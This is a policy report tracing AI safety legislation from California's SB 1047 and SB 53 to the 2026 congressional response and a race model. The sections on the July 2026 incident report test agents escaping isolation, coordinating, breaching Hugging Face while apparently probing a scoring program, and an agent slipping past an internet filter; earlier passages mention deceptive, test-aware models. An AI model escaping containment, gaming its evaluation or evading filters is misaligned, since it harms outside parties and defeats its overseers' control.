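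Newsom had also told a technology conference earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported. The blogger thezvi did not believe that Newsom found the bill too narrow, and thought heavy lobbying and political calculation were likelier explanations. This is a hostile critic's guess, but Newsom's later decisions give some evidence about his motives.

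### The report Newsom commissioned

Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern these models. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI company had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The bill's supporters therefore had some reason to expect the report to advise waiting.

In the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that policymakers should treat predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with history as evidence, along with past harm. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

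They drew one of their historical lessons from the oil industry. In 1968 a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. Exxon researchers later modelled future warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The companies causing the danger held some of the best evidence about it, which outsiders had no right to see.

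In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the computers connected to the early internet. It got out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Experts had warned about weak security years before, but by the time the internet became commercial its basic design was hard to change, which is another example of the Collingridge dilemma. The researchers chose these cases for their lessons, so the cases have the same weakness as other famous ones.

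Bommasani and colleagues also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them. Some models had behaved deceptively in experiments, and many could tell when someone was testing them. Much of this evidence came from the developers' own reports. No catastrophe had occurred, and experts still disagreed about whether severe harm was months or decades away.

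The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers would publish more about their safety practices, the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and the state would collect reports of harmful incidents.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener used much of this advice in his next bill, SB 53. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to none in May 2025, before the report was final, and the Assembly passed a fuller one by 45 to 7 in September (California Legislature, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. The table compares the bill he had vetoed with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025).

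| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | Main cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Depends on the duties below |
| Before training | Security, a shutdown capability and a written protocol | No separate duties | Engineering work and possible delay |
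| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it, with redactions allowed | Staff time, though large developers already had such plans |
| Release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Delayed or lost sales under SB 1047; staff time under SB 53 |
| Use inside the company | Same assessment and ban as for release | Send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Lost use of the model under SB 1047; staff time under SB 53 |
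| Outside checks | An independent audit every year | Say how far outside evaluators took part | Fees and access for auditors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Investigation and legal exposure |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who handle the most serious safety risks | Small, unless the developer retaliates |
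| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for harm or imminent threats | $1 million per violation | Up to hundreds of millions under SB 1047 |

The duties to write, publish and report mostly survived. California dropped the provisions that could have stopped a developer from training or selling a model. It also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, which critics thought technically infeasible and an obstacle to publicly downloadable models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 also omits checks on customers who rent computing power.

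An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of the law from the summer of 2025 that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the final text left them out. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments also removed protections for contractors who report dangers and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes.

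The definition of a reportable incident also changed, which matters more than the longer deadline. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model or the failure of an important control. SB 53 requires a report of a theft or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state will therefore receive fewer reports of near misses, which are among the best evidence about a disaster that has not yet happened.

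SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own published safety plan even if nobody is harmed, whereas the percentage fines in SB 1047 required harm or an imminent threat. But the developer writes the plan, so it has a reason to promise little.

SB 53 did not answer Newsom's main stated objections. It still covers only models trained with enormous computing power and still ignores where people use them. Its revenue threshold even concentrated most of the duties on a few large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give a good reason for focusing on companies, since developers now combine several models with other software, and a rule based on one model's training can soon be out of date. But Newsom did not give that reason in 2024. If the narrow coverage had been decisive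 for him, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the evidence of risk became stronger and the duties became easier for developers to meet. The legislature mentioned both changes in SB 53's findings, citing advances in AI capabilities and noting that major developers already published safety plans voluntarily. The California case alone doesn't show how much each change helped SB 53 become law.

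### The dispute over evidence

The argument about SB 1047 became a wider dispute about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani, Li and 15 other researchers wrote that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make major policy commitments. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted a plan for how policy should respond to different possible future conditions.

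The best argument for this standard is that a mistaken rule can last. A licensing system gives officials, consultants and established companies an interest in keeping it, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Regulators who do not know how a harm would occur may also require the wrong precautions, which impose the full burden of the rule but remove almost none of the risk.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Researchers can easily measure whether a chatbot produces insults, but they struggle to measure its effects on a whole society. Developers also choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also fund or employ many of the academics who study AI.

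The bias is worse for unprecedented harms, because a system can work well until the day it fails. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. The newsletter Transformer wrote in reply to critics of SB 1047 that, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues do not conclude that governments should ban whatever might be dangerous. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to require disclosure now, because disclosure is how the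 government would learn more.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of models, risk assessments, security documents, whistleblower protection and incident reports. They answer the objection that these are burdensome by saying that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones. Others fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence-based policy is supposed to work that way.

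The strongest objection to Casper and colleagues is that a cheap rule can still cost more than it is worth. Suppose a disclosure law costs developers $100 million a year and the possible loss is again $10 trillion. If the law removes 1% of the risk, it breaks even when the probability of disaster is 0.1% a year. If officials file the reports unread and the law removes only 0.01% of the risk, that probability has to be 10% a year. Casper and colleagues call the downside of extra paperwork practically negligible, but they measure neither its cost nor how much regulators would learn. Disclosure also gives little protection against a disaster that happens before anyone has studied the documents.

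Their argument also does not support everything in SB 1047. The bill required written protocols, audits and incident reports, which are process regulation, but it also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban was a substantive rule, and a developer could not be sure beforehand how a court would judge the risk. The two camps could therefore have agreed on most of the bill but disagreed about the ban, its most expensive clause.

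Casper and colleagues also object that five of the article's 17 writers did not disclose their company ties in it. This omission gave readers a fair reason to be more careful, but it does not refute the argument. In July 2025 all 17 wrote about the subject again, with three others who had worked on the California report, and this time they listed company ties. They acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used uncertainty to delay regulation, and said policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is thin. They asked governments to require more disclosure from large developers and to protect independent researchers from legal threats.

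By then both sides wanted governments to produce evidence by regulating, but they still disagreed about what should trigger a binding limit. The later article favoured agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which response, a method that Transformer also recommends. This lets people who disagree about how likely a danger is agree on what to do if signs of it appear. Someone must still choose the signs, and according to Transformer, researchers knew too little in 2024 to write particular ones into law.

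### Rules against harms already seen

Congress found it much easier to pass laws against harms that already had victims. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House approved it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for it, so lawmakers could meet people the law would help.

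The act also put little burden on AI developers. Its requirements fall on people who publish the images and websites that host them, and Meta supported it. The act and SB 1047 differed in both the evidence of harm and the burden on developers, so comparing them does not show which affected the outcome.

By the autumn of 2025, several families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers. On 13 October, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The same day, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared it would amount to a complete ban for minors.

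| | Lighter duties | Heavier restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Families had already reported deaths | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| The harm was still a prediction | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the more restrictive bill on chatbots, even though there were already victims, but signed SB 53, the lighter bill on catastrophic risk, before any such harm had happened. This suggests that what a rule prevented companies from doing mattered more to him than whether the harm had already happened. Four bills and one governor are too few to support a general rule, and SB 53 benefited from an extra year of research. AB 1064 might also have deprived children of something useful, so his veto does not necessarily mean that he put the companies first.

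Evidence still influences how heavy a burden politicians will accept in a law. Nearly every member of the House voted for the Take It Down Act even though it created a new crime and exposed websites to penalties. SB 53 mainly required large developers to formalise what many of them were already doing, yet it took two attempts and an expert report to enact.

### Laws that passed without a catastrophe

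The European Union (EU) adopted stricter rules than California, and did so earlier. Its Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024. Since August 2025 the act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

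In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the EU had fully adopted nine of their 15 measures and partly adopted five more. The United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

These duties are an exception to the pattern of low-cost rules, although they became law by an unusual route. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made general-purpose models a political issue, and legislators added duties covering them to the pending bill. In Kingdon's terms, a new product opened the policy window without hurting large numbers of people.

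Most of the developers that faced the heaviest duties were also foreign. Governments were less willing to impose such duties where Europe had its own companies to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI start-ups, argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves. The duties survived in a compromise. The Commission's power to fine developers under them was not due to begin until August 2026, so by July nobody knew how strictly the Commission would use that power.

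New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a path closer to California's. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027.

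In both states, the ban on release disappeared and most of the disclosure duties survived. Hochul deliberately brought New York's bill closer to California's law, so the New York result is not independent evidence. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, thought that aligning the laws of two large states would make both easier to defend against a federal attempt to override them.

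On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices, one of the measures California had given up. The law came days before AI agents attacked real computer systems, so the attack cannot explain it. An audit costs more than a published plan and lets outsiders check whether a developer follows its plan. It is still process regulation, and developers could keep building and selling their models.

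### The federal attempt to override the states

States adopted rules on AI after the federal government had cut back its own. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest AI models to share the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

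Supporters of overriding state law make a serious argument that the strictest state can in effect regulate everyone, because a company trains one model for the whole country. They also argue that 50 sets of rules could cost small companies more than large ones. California accepted similar reasoning within its own borders when it passed SB 53, which cancels local rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025. The law also allows the state to accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting standard in place of its own.

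But the House provision contained no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. It would have removed the only American rules on catastrophic risk that were under serious consideration. Bommasani and colleagues' California report describes a milder version of this problem with tobacco, where weak federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts.

After another attempt to override state AI laws failed in Congress, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depended on judges and on whether states feared losing the money. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws, with an exemption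 for child safety rules but none for rules on catastrophic risk.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois enacted its law the following summer. By then Congress had passed neither a national rule on catastrophic AI risk nor a general ban on state ones.

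## What changed after AI agents attacked real systems in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. An agent is an AI model that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. Over the following months, the break-in became a test of whether a visible incident could win support for a federal law on catastrophic AI risk.

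The damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, which programs use to identify themselves to each other. It found no evidence that they had altered its public models or the datasets its users rely on, according to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model had caused the breach while the company was testing their skill at cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

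OpenAI had told the models to look for ways into computer systems, so their skill at this was less alarming than their leaving the test environment and attacking another company. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

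### Proposals, promises and law

The table separates what people proposed or asked for, what companies did voluntarily and what became binding.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| July | More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies ask the government to prepare to pace automated AI research | Request |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Proposal |
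| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause parts of their training | Voluntary |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Public warning |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development | Request, with one voluntary promise |
| 15 September | Axios reports that two senators are pressing for a vote on their AI testing bill | Proposal |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause | Voluntary |
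| 29 September | Six technology executives sign an accord with President Trump | Voluntary |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Election |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens controls on AI chips | Binding |
| Early December | Senator Bernie Sanders calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence | Proposal |

Members of Congress had proposed most of these ideas before the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had circulated in early June. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill in 2025. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records another bill from 25 June, with one Republican sponsor. The incident therefore drew attention to existing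 proposals, much as the poisonous elixir of 1937 did for a drug bill then stalled in Congress.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside body would judge whether the plan was good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. This test is close to the break-even calculation, and the private body would supply the numbers for it.

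Hawley and Blumenthal want a federal programme to test and monitor advanced AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

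Companies acted faster than Congress. In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, the company said in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its outside cyberattack tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

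In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August, but OpenAI decided when it would begin and end.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to do only the first on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

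The White House accord committed companies to little more. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, and it relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Nobody can take a company to court for breaking the accord, though it left open the possibility of later regulation.

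The clearest binding federal action concerned China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia had increased pressure for tighter controls. As with the 2022 chip controls, the government found it easier to restrict a rival than to slow American developers.

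By early December, five months after the attacks, Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI. But that is a short time, and even the drug law of 1938 took about eight months.

### A kill switch that might not have applied

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) and other reports linked the bill to the attack. But the text Lieu's office released has a drafting date of 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill also might not have covered the attack.

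The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and cut off users, and to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company that defied the order could owe $20 million a day.

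Four kinds of event can count as a covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

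Only the second requires damage, so the government would not have to wait for victims. But even with a credible warning, it would have to wait for one of these events to happen before issuing an emergency order.

All four must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so Fox News concludes that the bill would "probably not" have applied. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt.

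The bill's exception covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

The bill may also fail to cover unreleased models. It applies to a company that offers a system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means only the model in question, the bill would exclude unreleased models, which have earned nothing, and even a successful new model during its first calendar year. A court might instead take the phrase to mean all of a company's large AI systems, and the bill would then cover the biggest developers whatever model they were testing.

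The department could correct that problem itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. The bill gives it no such power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exception.

There is good reason for some exception, because developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to find it before customers do. If every such result counted as an emergency, companies would have to file many useless reports and might test less. Congress could avoid this by exempting only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

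The FRONTIER Act comes closer to doing so. It requires developers to report "loss of control" of a model, with no exception for testing. The bill exempts only deception during tests that the developer designed to provoke it. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether it had to report the attack.

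The bill's drafting date helps explain the mismatch. Lieu and Moran had the bill ready when the public began paying attention, but it was written with other dangers in mind. Kingdon's policy windows leave little time to check whether a waiting proposal fits the event that opened them. In late November, the bill still contained the testing exception.

### What moved politicians

The attack was only one of several things that could have changed politicians' minds. Solender reports that several new bipartisan efforts began in September, in the week after current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The timing suggests that the warnings mattered. The gap of about two months after the attack does not show that the attack had little effect, because Congress is usually away for much of August. Hawley and Blumenthal relied on the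 attacks in their letter, not on the employees' warnings.

Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, warned when he resigned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested, so resigning probably cost him money, which gave people a reason to think he meant the warning. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants stronger regulation, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress. He offers no measurement, and the effects of the two events are hard to separate because a resignation over hypothetical dangers might have attracted much less attention if AI agents had not recently broken into a real company.

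The executives' statements are harder to interpret. When a chief executive says her own industry needs restraint, politicians can agree at less risk to themselves, but sceptics can discount what she says if they suspect a commercial motive.

Anger over data centres was growing before the attack. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two, voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction could give the same answer. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. That view is closer to the safety advocates' concern, though people could also hold it because they worry about jobs or schools.

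Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in the election. If that is right, AI did not give the Democrats their majorities. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House and a 56–44 Democratic majority in the Senate. These majorities may still do more for AI regulation than the attack did, because from January Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote.

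If all the Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong AI law could probably win 60 votes in the Senate but not enough to override a veto by Trump. Some narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections, might win much larger majorities. Congress could also attach provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

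Democrats disagree among themselves too. Lieu proposed a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. Separately, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate incidents and help write bills but has no power to pass them.

The largest unsettled question is how far federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where a Republican legislator from Utah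 objected that a three-year freeze on state rules was "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, repeated the industry's case for one national standard.

This change improves the bill for people who want strict rules, but it removes much of what the industry would have gained from supporting it. That may make the bill, which needs Republican votes, harder to pass.

### Disagreement about what an incident means

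People who expect AI regulation to follow a disaster often talk about "warning shots", limited incidents that others will take as evidence of a much larger danger. Whether people take an incident that way depends partly on what they already believed.

Suppose three legislators put the chance that AI will cause a $10 trillion loss at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. All agree that an attack like the one on Hugging Face is three times as likely if the larger danger is real. After the attack, they should raise their estimates to about 0.3%, 2.9% and 25%. The $100 billion measure from earlier, which would halve the risk, is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 2%. Only the second legislator changes her vote, because the first still thinks the measure costs too much and the third already supported it.

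In practice, legislators would also disagree about the factor of three. One may see agents that pursued an aim nobody had given them, and conclude that people could lose control of stronger systems. Another may see a company that told its models to practise hacking and then failed to secure the test. Both descriptions fit the facts. The second legislator might want better security for testing but see no reason to slow development.

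Small incidents can also lose their effect through repetition. By the end of September people had heard of attacks by OpenAI's agents, breaches by Anthropic's models and another escape from OpenAI's controls. These reports might persuade people that the problem is serious, or people might come to expect such incidents and ignore them. No one yet has good evidence about which effect is stronger.

An incident that alarms people can still lead to a poor response. A cyberattack by AI agents is a reason to restrain AI, but also a reason to give network defenders more capable agents. If most of the money and attention go to defence, developers may have a larger market for the capabilities that caused the alarm.

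Wiblin expects a worse incident to draw legislators who know little about AI into the debate, and he thinks the public might want to see AI companies punished. He predicts that many people would settle on a simple demand to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sanders has already proposed such a ban. The demand is easy to explain, but legislators would still have to decide which training runs to forbid and how inspectors would check compliance. Wiblin therefore wants people to draft careful laws before the next incident.

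### A race in which the size of the disaster makes no difference

Warning shots might fail even if everyone understood them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) mathematically models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

The model gives AGI a value *V* if it is safe, which it is with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, each rival suffers a loss *D*, whoever deployed it. The leader pays an investment cost *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

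Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), regardless of the size of the disaster.

Suppose safe AGI is worth $1 trillion, the investment costs $0.1 trillion, the chance of safety is 90% and the follower gets nothing. The table shows one rival's expected payoff for two sizes of disaster.

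| What happens | Disaster costs each rival $10 trillion | Disaster costs each rival $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −$0.2 trillion | −$1.2 trillion |
| The other deploys first | −$1 trillion | −$2 trillion |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the size of the disaster makes every deployment worse, but going first remains $0.8 trillion better than coming second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which a rival deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region covers values of *V* from about $0.11 trillion to $1.22 trillion with the smaller disaster, and extends to about $2.33 trillion with the larger one.

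A warning shot that only convinces the rivals that *D* is larger therefore does not slow them. It can even speed them up if each trusts its own AGI more than the other's. A rival that thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the other's 85%, sees an extra benefit in going first equal to 5% of *D*. That benefit doubles from $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion when *D* doubles from $10 trillion to $20 trillion.

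The conclusion depends on leaving out the table's last row. A rival that expects the other to wait can get zero by waiting too, which is better than losing $0.2 trillion by going first. Going first means an expected loss throughout the suicide region, so such a rival does better by waiting anywhere in it, and a larger disaster gives it more reason to wait.

Tan discusses a more hopeful 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes rivals before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each rival expects the other to continue. They therefore disagree mainly about whether rivals can come to trust each other's restraint. Tan thinks inspections could help while AGI is still far away, but that a country might rush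 out an unsafe system if it saw its rival about to succeed.

### The race model and the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays by pausing some training without a binding agreement. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company would have been unlikely to do this if it thought second place was worthless.

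The pauses are weak evidence against the model, however, because its main assumptions did not hold in 2026. Several AI companies had large and growing revenues, so coming second for a few weeks did not mean losing everything. In the model, if a follower keeps 40% of the value, the threshold for going first is five times as high. Tan assumes that the first to build AGI will gain decisive power, and nobody has yet tested that.

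The harm also fell unequally. A global catastrophe would hurt every developer, but the Hugging Face attack brought OpenAI hostile questions from Congress that its competitors could largely avoid. Harm that only the leader suffers does not cancel out of the comparison, so under the model it should encourage caution. OpenAI also learned that its controls were worse than it had thought. That lowers *π*, which appears in the condition for going first, though the effect is small when the prize is large.

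Other behaviour fits Tan's account better. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. Anthropic wanted others to join before it slowed down more generally. The companies accepted short delays to fix particular faults, but asked for an agreement before accepting a delay that might make them lose their competitive position.

Tan concludes that a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change what the rivals stand to gain or lose. One method is to make a developer deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would take a deposit of twice *D*, or $20 trillion in the first example, which Tan admits no one could pay. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region. The other method is to share the prize, but in the same example the follower would need about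 48% of it.

The Kill Switch Act's fines, which are capped at $20 million a day, are a private cost of this kind because only the company that defies an order pays them. On the earlier assumptions, leaving $50 billion of computing equipment idle costs about $41 million a day, so a company that would have to do this could save money by ignoring a shutdown order and paying the fine. If the company could use the equipment for other work worth 80% as much, obeying would cost about $8 million a day, which is less than the maximum fine. The bill also lets the government ask a court to enforce its orders, and a court order would be much harder for a developer to treat as a business expense.

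## How can the risk of something that has never happened be analysed?

Legislators who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10% cannot settle their disagreement by counting past catastrophes. Nuclear engineers once had the same difficulty. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for a combined 200 years or so without a core melting. If the chance of a melt had been 1.5% per reactor per year, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, so the true figure was probably lower. But the record fitted a yearly chance of one in 1,000 almost as well as one in a million.

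Engineers made more progress by studying the individual events that make up an accident. Pumps had failed, valves had stuck and operators had made mistakes often enough for people to count these events, even though no reactor core had melted.

### From a list of accidents to a probability

Engineers can analyse the risk of an event that has never happened using probabilistic risk assessment, which involves answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? In *WASH-1400*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Bartel (2016) credits this formulation to a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan.

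Analysts begin by listing scenarios and breaking each one into stages that must all happen before anyone is harmed. They estimate the probability of each stage, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Records are the best source for these estimates, followed by experiments, and for some stages there is only expert judgement. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of the scenario, and adding the probabilities of scenarios that do not overlap gives the total. The analysts then work out how far the total could be wrong and compare the total with a level of risk that somebody has decided to tolerate.

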